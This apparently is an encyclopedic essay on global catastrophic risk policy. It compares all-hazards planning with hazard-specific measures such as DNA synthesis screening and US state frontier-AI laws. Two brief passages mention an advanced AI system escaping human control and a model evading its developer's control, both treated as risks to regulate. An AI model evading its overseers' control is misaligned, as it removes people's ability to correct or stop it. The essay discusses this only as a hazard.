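# Advocacy and policy tools for reducing global catastrophic risk across all hazards

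## Global catastrophic risk and the all-hazards approach

Global catastrophic risk is the risk of events severe enough to harm or set back human civilisation worldwide. The usual examples are nuclear war, severe pandemics, large asteroid impacts, supervolcanic eruptions, abrupt climate change, and accidents or attacks involving new technologies such as artificial intelligence and engineered biology. Governments have mostly assigned each risk to a different ministry or agency. Since the early 2000s a small field of researchers has studied these risks as a group, and some advocacy organisations now ask governments to manage them that way. Their proposals borrow from the all-hazards approach, the emergency management practice of planning for many kinds of disaster together because they require many of the same capabilities.

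### Definitions

In December 2022, the US Congress defined global catastrophic risk in law as the risk of events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", and existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) uses the same wording. The statute, in Title 6 (*Domestic Security*) of the U.S. Code, sets no minimum number of deaths. It also has a third, looser term, "global catastrophic and existential threats", which includes anything that might cause the systemic failure of critical infrastructure. A solar storm that wrecked the American power grid but spared other continents could arguably count as such a threat without being a global catastrophe.

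Other definitions set numerical thresholds. Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the book that first defined the term, count a disaster as a global catastrophe if it kills 10 million people or costs $10 trillion. They exclude one that kills 10,000 people or costs $10 billion, and leave the range in between deliberately vague. Under a stricter convention, a disaster must kill a tenth of the world's population, today more than 800 million people. Some researchers have proposed a quarter.

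The 1918 influenza pandemic shows how much the choice of definition matters. Estimates of its toll run from 17.4 million to 100 million deaths, or between 1 and 5 per cent of the people then alive, according to ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*. Every estimate in that range exceeds the 10-million-death threshold, but none reaches 10 per cent of the population. For Covid-19, Sundaram and Mani (2025), in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, give about 7 million deaths, with upper estimates near 20 million. Whether Covid-19 meets the 10-million-death threshold therefore depends on the estimate used, and it falls far short of 10 per cent on any of them. The American definition could cover both pandemics, since "significantly harm" leaves room for judgement.

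None of these cut-offs has a deep justification. Baum and Barrett (2018), in *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk*, call the numerical thresholds arbitrary and prefer to define a global catastrophe as an event that exceeds the global human system's capacity to absorb it. This definition is closer to what people fear, but much harder to measure in advance. The 10 per cent threshold is also less firm than it looks, because the Global Challenges Foundation's *Components of Global Catastrophic Risks* describes it as 10 per cent killed or seriously harmed, which would include many more events. The choice of threshold matters to planners because it determines how many past events they can learn from. Wars, famines and epidemics have killed 10 million people, but hardly any event has killed 10 per cent of humanity.

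"Existential risk" also has a narrow and a wide sense. The American statute limits the term to extinction. The Global Priorities Project's *Existential Risk* (2017) also includes the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential, so a catastrophe that left survivors unable ever to rebuild society would qualify. Baum and Barrett distinguish three paths after a global catastrophe: extinction, survival without recovery, and recovery. The second is existential only in the wide sense. Here the term has its statutory meaning unless an author uses it differently.

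### From eruption to famine

Disaster specialists call the damaging event the hazard and distinguish it from exposure and vulnerability, which determine how many people it hurts. Exposure means the people, crops, buildings and networks in the hazard's path. Vulnerability means how easily they come to harm. In *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, Liu, Lauta and Maas describe hazards as the external source of peril and vulnerabilities as weaknesses within human systems.

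A supervolcanic eruption, of magnitude 8 on the Volcanic Explosivity Index, would devastate the surrounding region with ash and hot gas, but most of the damage would come through the climate. Sulphur dioxide would rise into the stratosphere and form fine droplets that spread around the globe and reflect sunlight. The Global Priorities Project estimates the resulting cooling at 3 to 5°C for several years. The eruption and the cooling are the hazard. The exposure is the farmland they affect, where shorter growing seasons and early frosts would cause harvests to fail in several grain-growing regions in the same year. Whether the failed harvests lead to famine depends on vulnerability. A country with large grain stores, money to buy abroad and a working rationing system is more likely to avoid famine than a poor importer whose suppliers have just banned exports.

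A smaller eruption has already caused some of these effects. Tambora, in Indonesia, erupted in 1815 at magnitude 7, and the following year cold and rain ruined harvests in western Europe and New England. Magnitude-8 eruptions are much rarer. The Global Priorities Project cites estimates of one every 30,000 to 130,000 years, while ÓhÉigeartaigh reports a range of 60,000 to 6 million years for eruptions on the scale of Toba, the Indonesian supervolcano that erupted about 74,000 years ago. Both think a single eruption is unlikely to cause human extinction.

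The size of a hazard is a poor guide to the harm it does. Sundaram and Mani describe work on "pinch points", places where shipping lanes, submarine cables and other globally important systems converge near volcanoes. A moderate eruption there could do global damage because so much is exposed. Researchers often express risk as hazard times vulnerability, sometimes with exposure as a third factor. Most of these quantities have no agreed units, so the formula is mainly a reminder that a government can reduce risk by lowering vulnerability or exposure even when it can't affect the hazard.

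Other disasters can start the same chain. Bostrom and Cirkovic point out that a large asteroid impact or a nuclear war would also fill the atmosphere with particles and disturb the climate. Once harvests fail, a food ministry faces much the same problem whatever the cause. *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2018 paper by Avin and colleagues, bases its classification on this observation, sorting scenarios by the critical system they damage, how the harm spreads and which safeguards fail.

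### From civil defence to all hazards

Emergency planners reached a similar idea through practical experience. After the Second World War, Western governments built civil defence organisations to protect civilians from air and then nuclear attack. The US Federal Civil Defense Act of 1950 supported shelters, sirens and evacuation plans for a war with the Soviet Union, while a separate law of the same year covered federal help after natural disasters. State and local officials had to work with both laws. They dealt with floods and tornadoes far more often than with air attacks, and the sirens, radios and emergency stores bought for war were also useful in peacetime.

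During the 1970s the federal government increasingly accepted this "dual use". In 1979 the National Governors' Association published a guide to what it called comprehensive emergency management, which covered every type of disaster and every phase from reducing the danger to rebuilding. That year President Carter merged scattered federal programmes into the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). Congress repealed the civil defence act in 1994. Britain moved more slowly. Its 1948 act concerned hostile attack by a foreign power. A 1986 act let local authorities use civil defence resources in peacetime emergencies, and the Civil Contingencies Act replaced the old framework in 2004. New Zealand had passed its own all-hazards statute in 2002.

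Civil defence law described emergencies by their cause, an enemy attack, while the newer laws describe them by their effects. The U.S. Code, for example, defines a catastrophic incident as any natural or man-made disaster that results in extraordinary levels of casualties, damage or disruption. Its list of basic needs (food, water, shelter, communications, sanitation and health services, public safety) applies whatever the cause. Congress passed these definitions, along with that of global catastrophic risk, as part of a defence authorisation act, and the Code's editors placed them alongside existing emergency-management law. The Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of FEMA are responsible for the associated duties.

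The central claim of the all-hazards approach is that different disasters require many of the same functions, although part of each function remains specific to the hazard.

| Function | Largely common to all hazards | Specific to the hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Phone alerts, broadcasts, a chain of people authorised to issue them | Disease surveillance, volcano monitoring, missile detection |
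| Communications | Backup networks, trusted spokespeople | The advice itself: stay indoors, evacuate, boil water |
| Medical surge (treating far more patients than usual) | Reserve staff, beds, triage rules | Vaccines, burn care, treatment for radiation |
| Logistics | Fuel, transport, stores of food and water | Protective equipment, seed for cold-tolerant crops |
| Continuity of government | Succession rules, alternative sites, records | Protection of staff from infection, blast or fallout |

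All-hazards planning usually begins with a national risk assessment, in which a government compares the threats its country faces. Recchia and Belfield, two risk researchers at Cambridge, highlight Britain's assessment, which compares natural disasters, pandemics, cyberattacks, space weather and infrastructure collapse, and helps local responders prepare for the most damaging scenarios.

The all-hazards approach assumes that a stricken area can get help from outside. A flooded county turns to its state, the state to the federal government, and a small country to its neighbours. A global catastrophe strains this assumption because there may be no unaffected neighbour with supplies to spare. The same functions are still necessary, but experience of running them during a hurricane may be little help in running them for two years without imports.

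### Prevention, preparedness, response and recovery

Emergency managers divide their work into phases. In Australia these are prevention, preparedness, response and recovery. New Zealand uses reduction, readiness, response and recovery, and American manuals often use "mitigation" for the first phase. Prevention stops the event or makes it smaller. For an engineered pandemic, that could mean controls on laboratories and on the sale of synthetic DNA. Preparedness is what a government does beforehand in case prevention fails, such as storing masks, training staff and rehearsing decisions. Response is the work done during the emergency, such as tracing contacts, treating the sick and keeping food supplies moving. Recovery restores services and livelihoods, which might take decades after a global catastrophe.

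The mix of available measures differs greatly between hazards. The Global Priorities Project notes that astronomers had found around 94 per cent of nearby asteroids a kilometre or more across by 2017, and that early discovery gives time to prepare and, for all but the largest objects, perhaps to attempt a deflection. Nobody can stop a supervolcanic eruption, and the Project sees little to do about one beyond better prediction and greater resilience, above all through foods that grow without sunlight. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, by Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, divides defences against extinction into three successive layers: preventing a catastrophe from starting, responding before it becomes global, and remaining resilient if it does.

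### Why protection may fall short

A public good is something that nobody can be excluded from and that one person can use without leaving less for others. Markets supply such goods poorly because a company that averted a pandemic, for example, could not charge everyone who benefited. Within a country, the state can tax everyone to pay for them. No comparable authority exists between countries, so the Global Priorities Project expects governments to underinvest in reducing existential risk for the same reason that companies do.

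Suppose, for illustration, that a programme costs $1 billion and averts $10 billion in expected losses, spread evenly over the world's people. The benefit to humanity is ten times the cost, but a country with 4 per cent of the world's population, roughly the American share, receives only $400 million of it. New Zealand receives less than $7 million. A government that counts only the benefits to its own citizens will therefore decline to fund the programme or wait for someone else to pay. Future generations, who would gain most from avoiding extinction, cannot vote for the programme or help fund it.

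The free-rider argument fits prevention better than preparedness. If one country stops a dangerous pathogen from escaping, everyone gains, but a national grain reserve mainly feeds the country that bought it. Short political horizons might explain why a country neglects its own stores, which free riding cannot. Recchia and Belfield observe that many of these risks could take decades to arise, that each is unlikely, and that the costs of acting fall now. A minister who funds a reserve spends the money this year, but the disaster that would justify the decision will probably not come during that minister's career. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge adds that the civil service often lacks the technical expertise, agility and imagination to make up for politicians' inattention.

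Psychology may make matters worse, because people judge a danger by how easily they can recall an example, and no one can recall a global catastrophe of the largest kind. People also respond weakly to scale. In a 1992 study that the Global Priorities Project describes, researchers asked three groups what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds. The answers were $80, $78 and $88. The experiment is better evidence about individual judgement than about how states act.

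States sometimes overcome these obstacles. The Montreal Protocol, which came into force in 1989, restricts the chemicals that deplete the ozone layer. Nearly every country has ratified it, although it had no central enforcer and many of its benefits go to people not yet born. Undersupply is therefore a tendency rather than a certainty, and organised pressure might change it.

### Who does the pressing

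Several kinds of organisation work on these risks, and readers should know which kind produced a publication. A research institute such as CSER, which is part of a university, produces scholarship, though it may also brief officials. A think tank directs its analysis at policy from the start; Baum and Barrett's Global Catastrophic Risk Institute describes itself as one. A funder pays for others' work and influences the field by choosing what to support. Funders can be governments as well as philanthropists; Finland's foreign ministry, for example, paid for the Global Priorities Project's report. An advocacy organisation seeks particular decisions from those in power, such as a new law, a budget line or a clause in a national plan, and should be judged by whether it obtains them and whether they do any good. These categories overlap. The Global Challenges Foundation, for example, aims both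 to raise awareness and to change global governance.

Those who want governments to act disagree about where to start. Some think a government should manage catastrophic risks together, with shared assessments, plans and laws, and Rumtin Sepasspour has set out a policy framework for doing so. Others would address one hazard at a time, through specialists in nuclear weapons, pandemics or AI who know what makes each of them dangerous. A third group focuses on the causes and weaknesses the hazards share, and on the international institutions that might govern them. Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues (2023) share this concern in *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, a report for the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction and the International Science Council.

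## The case for handling catastrophic risks together

*All-Hazards Policy for Global Catastrophic Risk* (2023) was the first report to apply the all-hazards framework from emergency management to global catastrophic risk. Rumtin Sepasspour, a former policy official in Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, wrote the report, and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) funded and published it. According to the institute's summary, policy in this field often deals with one risk at a time and so misses measures that would reduce several at once. Sepasspour co-founded Global Shield, an organisation that promotes all-hazards policy, so the report also sets out an advocate's agenda.

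Advocates of handling catastrophic risks together do not necessarily want to break up the specialist agencies. In the opinion article *Ignoring global catastrophic risk threatens American national security*, former members of Congress Carson and Rogers note that the health department already prepares for pandemics, NASA tracks asteroids, the State Department works on arms control and the Pentagon studies emerging technologies. They object that each agency has its own priorities, resources and sense of urgency, and that nobody had ever assessed all the risks together or made a plan for them. Sepasspour and Courtney Tee made the same argument in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), describing risk governance as slow and "at times boring" work that might decide whether people survive.

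### Overarching and cross-cutting policy

Overarching policy is one of two types of all-hazards policy that Sepasspour identifies. It manages global catastrophic risks as a set, and he sorts it by seven functions: govern, understand, prevent, prepare, respond, communicate and collaborate. Governments already have instruments for most of these functions, but they built nearly all of them for smaller emergencies.

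The first step in governing a risk is deciding who is responsible for it. Under the UK government's Resilience Action Plan, each risk in the National Security Risk Assessment has a lead department that plans for it. Specialists stay in charge, and the centre of government knows who is responsible for each risk. Some American states are also appointing a coordinator. In April 2026, Alabama's governor signed a law creating a chief resilience officer, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *What is a resilience plan and why are more governments adopting them* (2026).

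The main tool for understanding catastrophic risks is the national risk assessment. In *Nobody is preparing for the worst day in history* (2026), Jehn wants governments to add nuclear war, a huge volcanic eruption and a continent-wide blackout to their assessments. CSER puts more emphasis on improving how governments produce the assessments, including through better forecasting of emerging issues and more scientists inside government.

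Prevention is harder to handle across all hazards, because most preventive measures act on only one. GCRI's summary gives "reducing drivers" of catastrophic risk as an example of overarching policy, but this is more an aim than a policy instrument. In *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance*, Rhodes and Kemp (2024) propose a more specific measure, "tail risk treaties", under which states would rapidly step up their action when early warning signs of catastrophic change appeared.

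Carson and Rogers point to continuity plans as a way to prepare for catastrophes. These plans keep the basic functions of government running, with measures ranging from bunkers to emergency communication networks. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, considers such plans the foundation of all-hazards resilience and thinks the current American ones are outdated. For responding to emergencies, the Government of Canada runs an operations centre that uses the same all-hazards approach to support provinces in any kind of emergency.

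Britain communicates the threats it has assessed to the public through its National Risk Register, which the UK government (2026) recently updated. Collaboration is less developed. *The International Panel on Global Catastrophic Risks (IPGCR)* proposes an expert body that would report only on risks of civilisational collapse or extinction, with particular attention to how those risks interact. Jehn makes a narrower proposal, perhaps easier to negotiate, that countries agree on emergency trade rules before harvests fail.

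Sepasspour's second type, cross-cutting policy, concerns specific subjects that touch several catastrophic risks. He identifies ten areas:

- foreign policy and relations between states
- politics and the way countries are governed
- defence and security
- the economy and the financial system
- the environment and natural resources
- buildings and infrastructure
- health, including medical care
- information and knowledge
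- innovation and technology
- culture and society

A single policy can reduce the harm from several hazards. For example, a rule requiring electricity companies to keep spare transformers would limit the damage from both solar storms and sabotage. A policy may also need to account for several hazards. A finance ministry that sets limits on public debt should know that a pandemic or a failed harvest could force the state to borrow heavily. Yang and Sandberg (2022) offer a more ambitious example in *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks*. They argue that the outcome of many, if not all, catastrophic risks depends on how well human groups perform, so improving collective intelligence would increase resilience to a wide variety of them.

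Together, the ten areas cover almost everything a government does. The list doesn't rank them, so it is little help to a minister who has money for only two. It is more useful as a checklist, for example for a transport or finance official who has never thought of catastrophic risk as part of the job.

The report's recommendations are modest for such a broad framework. Sepasspour asks researchers to study all-hazards policy and the conditions that create or worsen catastrophic risk, and research organisations and funders to support that work. The report also recommends that advocates demand more of this research and turn it into options for policymakers, and that policymakers develop policies with the experts' help. In 2023, the all-hazards position was therefore largely a plan to find good policies. Whether that plan is worth pursuing depends on four arguments.

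### Shared capabilities

The simplest argument is that a government can save money by paying once for a capability that several catastrophes require. *No place to hide?* (2026), a review of research on which regions are most resilient to catastrophe, gives this argument some support. It groups hazards by how they cause harm. Nuclear winter and an eruption the size of Tambora's both reduce crop yields. A large cyberattack, a severe geomagnetic storm and a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (the burst of energy from a nuclear weapon exploded far above the ground) all shut down the electricity grid. A city that can run its water pumps on generators for a month has some protection from all three, even before anyone knows which one caused the outage.

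Specialists in particular hazards have moved some way towards this view. For the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Towards an All-Hazards Approach to Emergency Preparedness and Response*, nuclear planners worked with experts on chemical accidents and national risk management. The Fukushima disaster of 2011, in which an earthquake and tsunami led to a reactor accident, had made it hard to treat nuclear emergencies separately from other hazards. The OECD also recommends that its members adopt an all-hazards approach to national risk governance.

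Most of the overlap between hazards comes after the damage has begun. An arms control treaty does nothing about a volcano, and a telescope that finds asteroids won't detect a new virus. Even the overlap in response has limits. Canada's operations centre reviews separate contingency plans every year for floods, wildfires and hurricanes, which are far more alike than a pandemic and a nuclear war. The evidence for common pathways also omits one of the risks that most worry advocates. *No place to hide?* covers hazards including cyberattacks and pandemics, but not AI as a risk of its own. It is not obvious which stockpile or backup system would help if an advanced AI system escaped human control.

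A capability that helps in one catastrophe may be a handicap in another. During Covid-19, islands recorded 64.8 excess deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 194.3 elsewhere, according to El-Balad's *Adapt Research Ltd Maps Global Catastrophic Risk Gaps in 152 Papers* (2026), a news summary of the review. Places that set out to exclude or eliminate the virus recorded 2.1 fewer deaths per 100,000 than expected, while other places recorded 166.5 more. These comparisons are between different kinds of place, so they can't show how much of the difference isolation caused. Even if isolation did help, an island that imports its fuel and fertiliser would still be in serious trouble if a nuclear war stopped the ships. The reviewers found that isolation, self-sufficiency, good governance and decentralisation often appear as sources of resilience, but that their benefits are not necessarily additive.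 They considered the evidence too weak to combine into a single ranking of countries.

Sharing systems also creates a risk. If every ministry relies on the same backup network, one fault can disable them all, and a hostile state will look for that fault. Some duplication between agencies is therefore worth paying for.

### Robustness when probabilities are unknown

The second argument is that a government that concentrates on the hazard it thinks most likely may well choose the wrong one, because the probabilities are so uncertain. Nobody knows the annual probability of a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic to within a factor of two, and estimates for some other hazards are worse. In a summary of its 2024 assessment of six risks, RAND expects the danger from asteroids and supervolcanoes to stay constant while global catastrophic risk as a whole probably rises over the next decade, but it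 considers the risk from AI too uncertain to estimate. Because of this kind of uncertainty, The Strategist's *Wildcard scenarios*, a commentary on planning for technological shocks, recommends agility and recovery over preparation for any specific event.

In a hypothetical example, three hazards, A, B and C, would each do the same amount of harm and have annual probabilities of 1, 0.5 and 0.2 per cent. A government can afford only one of two measures. The specialised measure cuts the probability of hazard A by 20 per cent and leaves the others unchanged, while the general measure cuts all three probabilities by 10 per cent.

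The specialised measure saves 20 per cent of 1 per cent, or 0.2 percentage points a year. The general measure saves 10 per cent of the 1.7 per cent total, or 0.17 points. On these estimates the specialised measure is slightly better. Now suppose the experts had swapped the probabilities of A and C.

| | Hazard A | Hazard B | Hazard C | Specialised measure saves | General measure saves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
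| Original estimates | 1% | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.20 points | 0.17 points |
| A and C swapped | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1% | 0.04 points | 0.17 points |

The error costs the specialised measure four-fifths of its value and makes no difference to the general one.

In symbols, let *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ be the three probabilities, *s* the proportion by which the specialised measure cuts the first, and *g* the proportion by which the general measure cuts each of them. The general measure saves more when

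*g* × (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃) > *s* × *p*₁

or, rearranged, when *g* > *s* × *p*₁ / (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃). With the original estimates the break-even point is 0.20 × 1 / 1.7, or about 11.8 per cent. A general measure that cut every hazard by 12 per cent would beat the specialised one even if the experts were right.

The government would need to be more than about 81 per cent confident in its original estimates to justify specialising. If it gives those estimates a probability *q* of being correct and the swapped ones 1 − *q*, the specialised measure saves 0.20*q* + 0.04(1 − *q*) points on average, which exceeds 0.17 only above that threshold. Few analysts would claim that much confidence in a ranking of rare catastrophes.

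This is a real advantage, but the government could also get it by dividing its money among three specialised programmes. If a third of the money bought a third of the effect, each programme would cut its own hazard by 6.7 per cent, and together they would save 0.11 points whichever estimates were correct. The general measure still does better, but only because the example assumes that it cuts all three hazards by 10 per cent for the same money. The example doesn't show whether any actual measure is that effective, which is an empirical question.

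The formula also leaves out cost. If the general measure cost twice as much as the specialised one, it would have to cut each hazard by about 23.5 per cent to give the same value for money.

Unequal losses can change which measure is most valuable. Suppose hazard C would kill a hundred times as many people as A or B. Its 0.2 per cent chance in the original case would then count for as much as a 20 per cent chance of A or B, and the general measure would be more than ten times as valuable as the specialised measure against A. But a specialised measure that cut the risk from C by 20 per cent would be nearly twice as valuable as the general one. Anyone who thinks that one hazard accounts for most of the expected deaths therefore has good reason to concentrate on it.

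Finally, the formula treats the hazards as unconnected. If A caused half of all occurrences of B, cutting A by 20 per cent would also cut B by 10 per cent. The specialised measure would then save 0.25 points instead of 0.2, and the break-even point for the general measure would rise to 14.7 per cent. Connections between hazards can strengthen the case for a specialised measure if it targets the hazard that causes the others.

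### Interactions between risks

Advocates usually treat those connections as a reason to manage the risks together. In another article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Sepasspour (2023) traces nuclear weapons, climate change, pandemics and advanced technologies to common drivers such as geopolitical competition, economic growth and technological advance. The European Leadership Network's *How to save the world* (2025), a policy handbook from a group better known for its work on nuclear conflict, also stresses that the risks are interconnected and looks for lessons that apply to several of them.

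The argument is strongest where a measure against one danger makes another worse. For example, a government might cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. The particles fall out within a year or two, so aircraft would have to replace them continually. If a war or a pandemic grounded the aircraft, temperatures would rise quickly during that emergency. A climate ministry working alone could reasonably overlook this, since it has no responsibility for wars or pandemics. An assessment covering climate, war and pandemics together would be more likely to reveal the problem. Baum and Barrett recommend this kind of integrated assessment, which combines several lines of research to inform a practical decision, for catastrophic risk as a whole.

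Such an assessment soon becomes large. RAND's six risks form 15 pairs, and assessors need to examine each pair in both directions, since the effect of a pandemic on the chance of war may differ from the reverse effect. Most of these 30 links have little or no data. Assessors will have to choose a few that seem important, and that choice will depend on judgement as much as any ranking of single hazards does.

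Interactions between risks are also a clearer reason to assess them together than to manage them together. If analysts find that a climate project depends on uninterrupted flights, climate specialists are still the best people to redesign it. No emergency management agency can do much about geopolitical competition, which is one of the common drivers. One might conclude from Sepasspour's list of drivers that governments should work on them directly, through diplomacy and international institutions, which is a different programme from improving national plans.

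### Broader political support

The fourth argument is that a politician who cares about pandemics and another who worries about attacks on the power grid can vote for the same bill if it covers both. The American law of 2022 began as a bill of this kind. Republican Rob Portman and Democrat Gary Peters introduced it in the Senate, and Republican Michael McCaul and Democrat Dina Titus introduced the companion bill in the House. Carson and Rogers also sat in Congress for different parties.

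Survey research by John Kerr, Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson, summarised by Adapt Research, found that New Zealanders want their government to take catastrophic threats seriously. The philosophers Shulman and Thornley argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on reducing catastrophic risk. They think this analysis is a better guide for democracies than arguments from the interests of distant future generations, which would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today. However, their argument supports a programme against a single hazard as well as it supports one covering all hazards.

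The evidence of political support is weaker than it looks. The bill's sponsors asked mainly for an assessment and a review of continuity plans, which cost little and threaten no industry. Support from both parties for a study is little evidence that the same coalition would back a proposal to buy a year's supply of grain or restrict a profitable technology. It also doesn't show that a broad bill attracts more votes than a narrow one, since Congress has also passed measures on pandemics and asteroids with support from both parties. The New Zealand result has a similar weakness, because people who want the government to take a threat seriously may still prefer to spend the money on hospitals.

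A broad label can also reduce support. Many people who have lost a relative to an epidemic or a home to a flood organise around that experience, but hardly anyone organises around global catastrophic risk in general. *Tips for advancing GCR and food resilience policy*, a set of rules of thumb for advocates based on interviews with nine policy experts, concludes that framing is important. All nine had some interest in effective altruism, a movement whose members often give priority to these risks, and the paper warns that they are not a representative sample. Advocates may do best to use the all-hazards framework with officials and talk to voters about food, power and medicine.

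### When "all-hazards" becomes a label

The most damaging objection comes from people who agree that governments should prepare for global catastrophes but fear that an all-hazards plan will in practice cover only hazards such as floods and storms. For example, New Zealand has an all-hazards law, but Boyd and Wilson (2025) found that a draft government briefing on long-term resilience to hazards concentrated on familiar local natural hazards and left out global catastrophic risk. They want the government to add large-scale nuclear conflict, large volcanic eruptions with global effects, and bioengineered pandemics.

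American resilience plans could follow the same pattern. Pew attributes the growing number of state plans to disasters becoming more frequent, complex and costly, and an official asked to address that trend will naturally start with the floods and hurricanes that come most years. Britain assesses a wider range of threats than most countries, but its government still accepts that it should have been better prepared for Covid-19.

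Short political horizons discourage spending on rare catastrophes and lead planners to focus on familiar disasters. If a department can meet its all-hazards obligations with a plan for floods, it has little reason to write one for nuclear winter.

Sepasspour's framework provides part of an answer. He uses "overarching policy" to mean policy that covers global catastrophic risks as a set, which is a much shorter list than all emergencies. A resilience strategy that omits nuclear war and engineered pandemics therefore doesn't qualify. But this is only a definition, and a government can adopt the term and still write a generic plan.

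A better safeguard is to test each general capability against named extreme cases and ask for quantities. Many household emergency guides recommend three days of food. A harvest failure lasting two years is more than 240 times as long. Households could not store that much food, so the government would need a different plan, with rationing, changes in what farmers grow and perhaps the foods that Jehn wants governments to test now because they need little sunlight or fertiliser. Both plans come under "food supply" in an all-hazards document, and without quantities a reader could not tell that the three-day plan is useless for a two-year harvest failure.

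A commentary from the Federation of American Scientists on an earlier version of the American bill also argues that whoever writes the plans should have to update and test them regularly. It anticipates the objection that this is unnecessary bureaucracy and replies that the stakes justify it. The objection would be fair if the tests covered only hurricanes. An exercise that assumes two failed harvests, closed borders and no help from abroad would at least show ministers which of their general plans stop working, and how soon.

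## The case for handling one hazard at a time

Supporters of specialised policy want governments to focus on the few hazards that could do the most damage, and to leave each one to specialists. Generators and backup radios help in many emergencies, but they don't prevent pandemics. Prevention depends on details that a general emergency manager has no reason to know, such as which genetic sequences are dangerous or how an AI company protects its models from theft.

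### Where the risk lies

The earlier comparison of a general and a specialised measure favoured the specialised one when a single hazard accounts for most of the expected losses. If that hazard's share were 95 per cent, a general measure would have to work almost as well against it as the specialised one to be the better choice, and few do.

Some researchers think extinction risk is this concentrated, partly because of the fossil record. The charity evaluator GiveWell (2014) counted five mass extinctions in about 540 million years, or roughly one every 100 million years. That puts the chance of a comparable natural catastrophe in a given century at about one in a million, though GiveWell could easily have believed a figure a hundred times higher or lower. If new technologies had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing such a catastrophe, a number chosen only for illustration, natural hazards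 would make up about 0.1 per cent of the total risk, and only 9 per cent even at the hundredfold higher figure. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom GiveWell quotes, also attributes most existential risk to human activity, and much of it to future advances in fields such as biotechnology and machine intelligence.

The weak point of this argument is its figure for technological risk, because there is no fossil record from which to estimate it. GiveWell guessed that technological risks were significantly higher than natural ones, but "with very limited confidence", and RAND considered the risk from AI too uncertain to estimate. Carl Shulman also warned GiveWell that people who believe a risk is large are more likely to publish estimates of it. The risk is also spread across more hazards if the concern is any disaster that kills tens of millions, because the total then includes influenza and Tambora-sized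 eruptions. Someone who worries mainly about extinction therefore has a better reason to specialise than someone who worries about the next global famine.

### DNA synthesis screening

Companies make DNA to order from sequences that laboratories send them, usually for ordinary research. Companies that screen orders compare each sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and verify who the customer is. If either check raises a concern, staff can ask for an explanation or refuse the order. Some laboratories now own benchtop machines that make DNA on site, so a screening policy has to deal with those as well.

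Screening in the United States was voluntary until 5 November 2026, when the government issued a national policy on it. Researchers with federal funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines from approved suppliers, which must check customers and orders, according to 王 (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*. The policy will take full effect in October 2027, after a 340-day phase-in.

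The biosecurity experts whom 王 quotes welcome the policy but find it incomplete. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thinks it will make misuse harder, but he finds some of its wording vague and thinks it should also cover customers without federal funding. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* points out that Congress could extend the rules to everyone, using existing text. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins objects that the policy applies only in the United States and that synthesis is not the only route to a dangerous pathogen. The National Institute of Standards and Technology is responsible for enforcing the policy, but Drew Endy of Stanford doubts it will have enough money to do so.

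Even so, the policy assigns a definite task to identifiable companies, and outsiders can measure the results. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) describes what the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio would count as success by 2030. More than 80 per cent of providers would screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent would correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Legitimate customers would still get DNA cheaply and easily. Nobody has set comparable targets for all-hazards policy in general, and it is hard to see what unit they would use.

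Specialised policy can also attract specialised support. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) attributes the issue's momentum in Washington to a rare combination of national security concern in both parties, biosecurity incidents, and an industry that wants the requirements in law. Companies that already pay for screening have an interest in a rule that binds their competitors, whereas a bill on general resilience has no equivalent industry behind it. Hopkins also suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep their access to American customers, which would partly answer Gronvall's complaint about territory. However, close industry involvement risks regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves.

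Gronvall specializes in one hazard, but her last criticism supports the case for all-hazards planning. She considers screening necessary but only one tool among many, and wants more spending on vaccines, hospital preparedness and other measures that would help in any pandemic, natural or deliberate. All-hazards planners want some of the same capabilities.

### State laws on frontier AI

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced general-purpose models. All three laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and put the heaviest duties on "large" developers, defined as those with annual revenue above $500 million. They define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property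 damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Fifty deaths is far below Bostrom and Cirkovic's figure of 10 million, so the laws cover many events that would not be global catastrophes.

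| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Takes effect 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Published safety framework | Required | Required | Required |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency and the attorney general |
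| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

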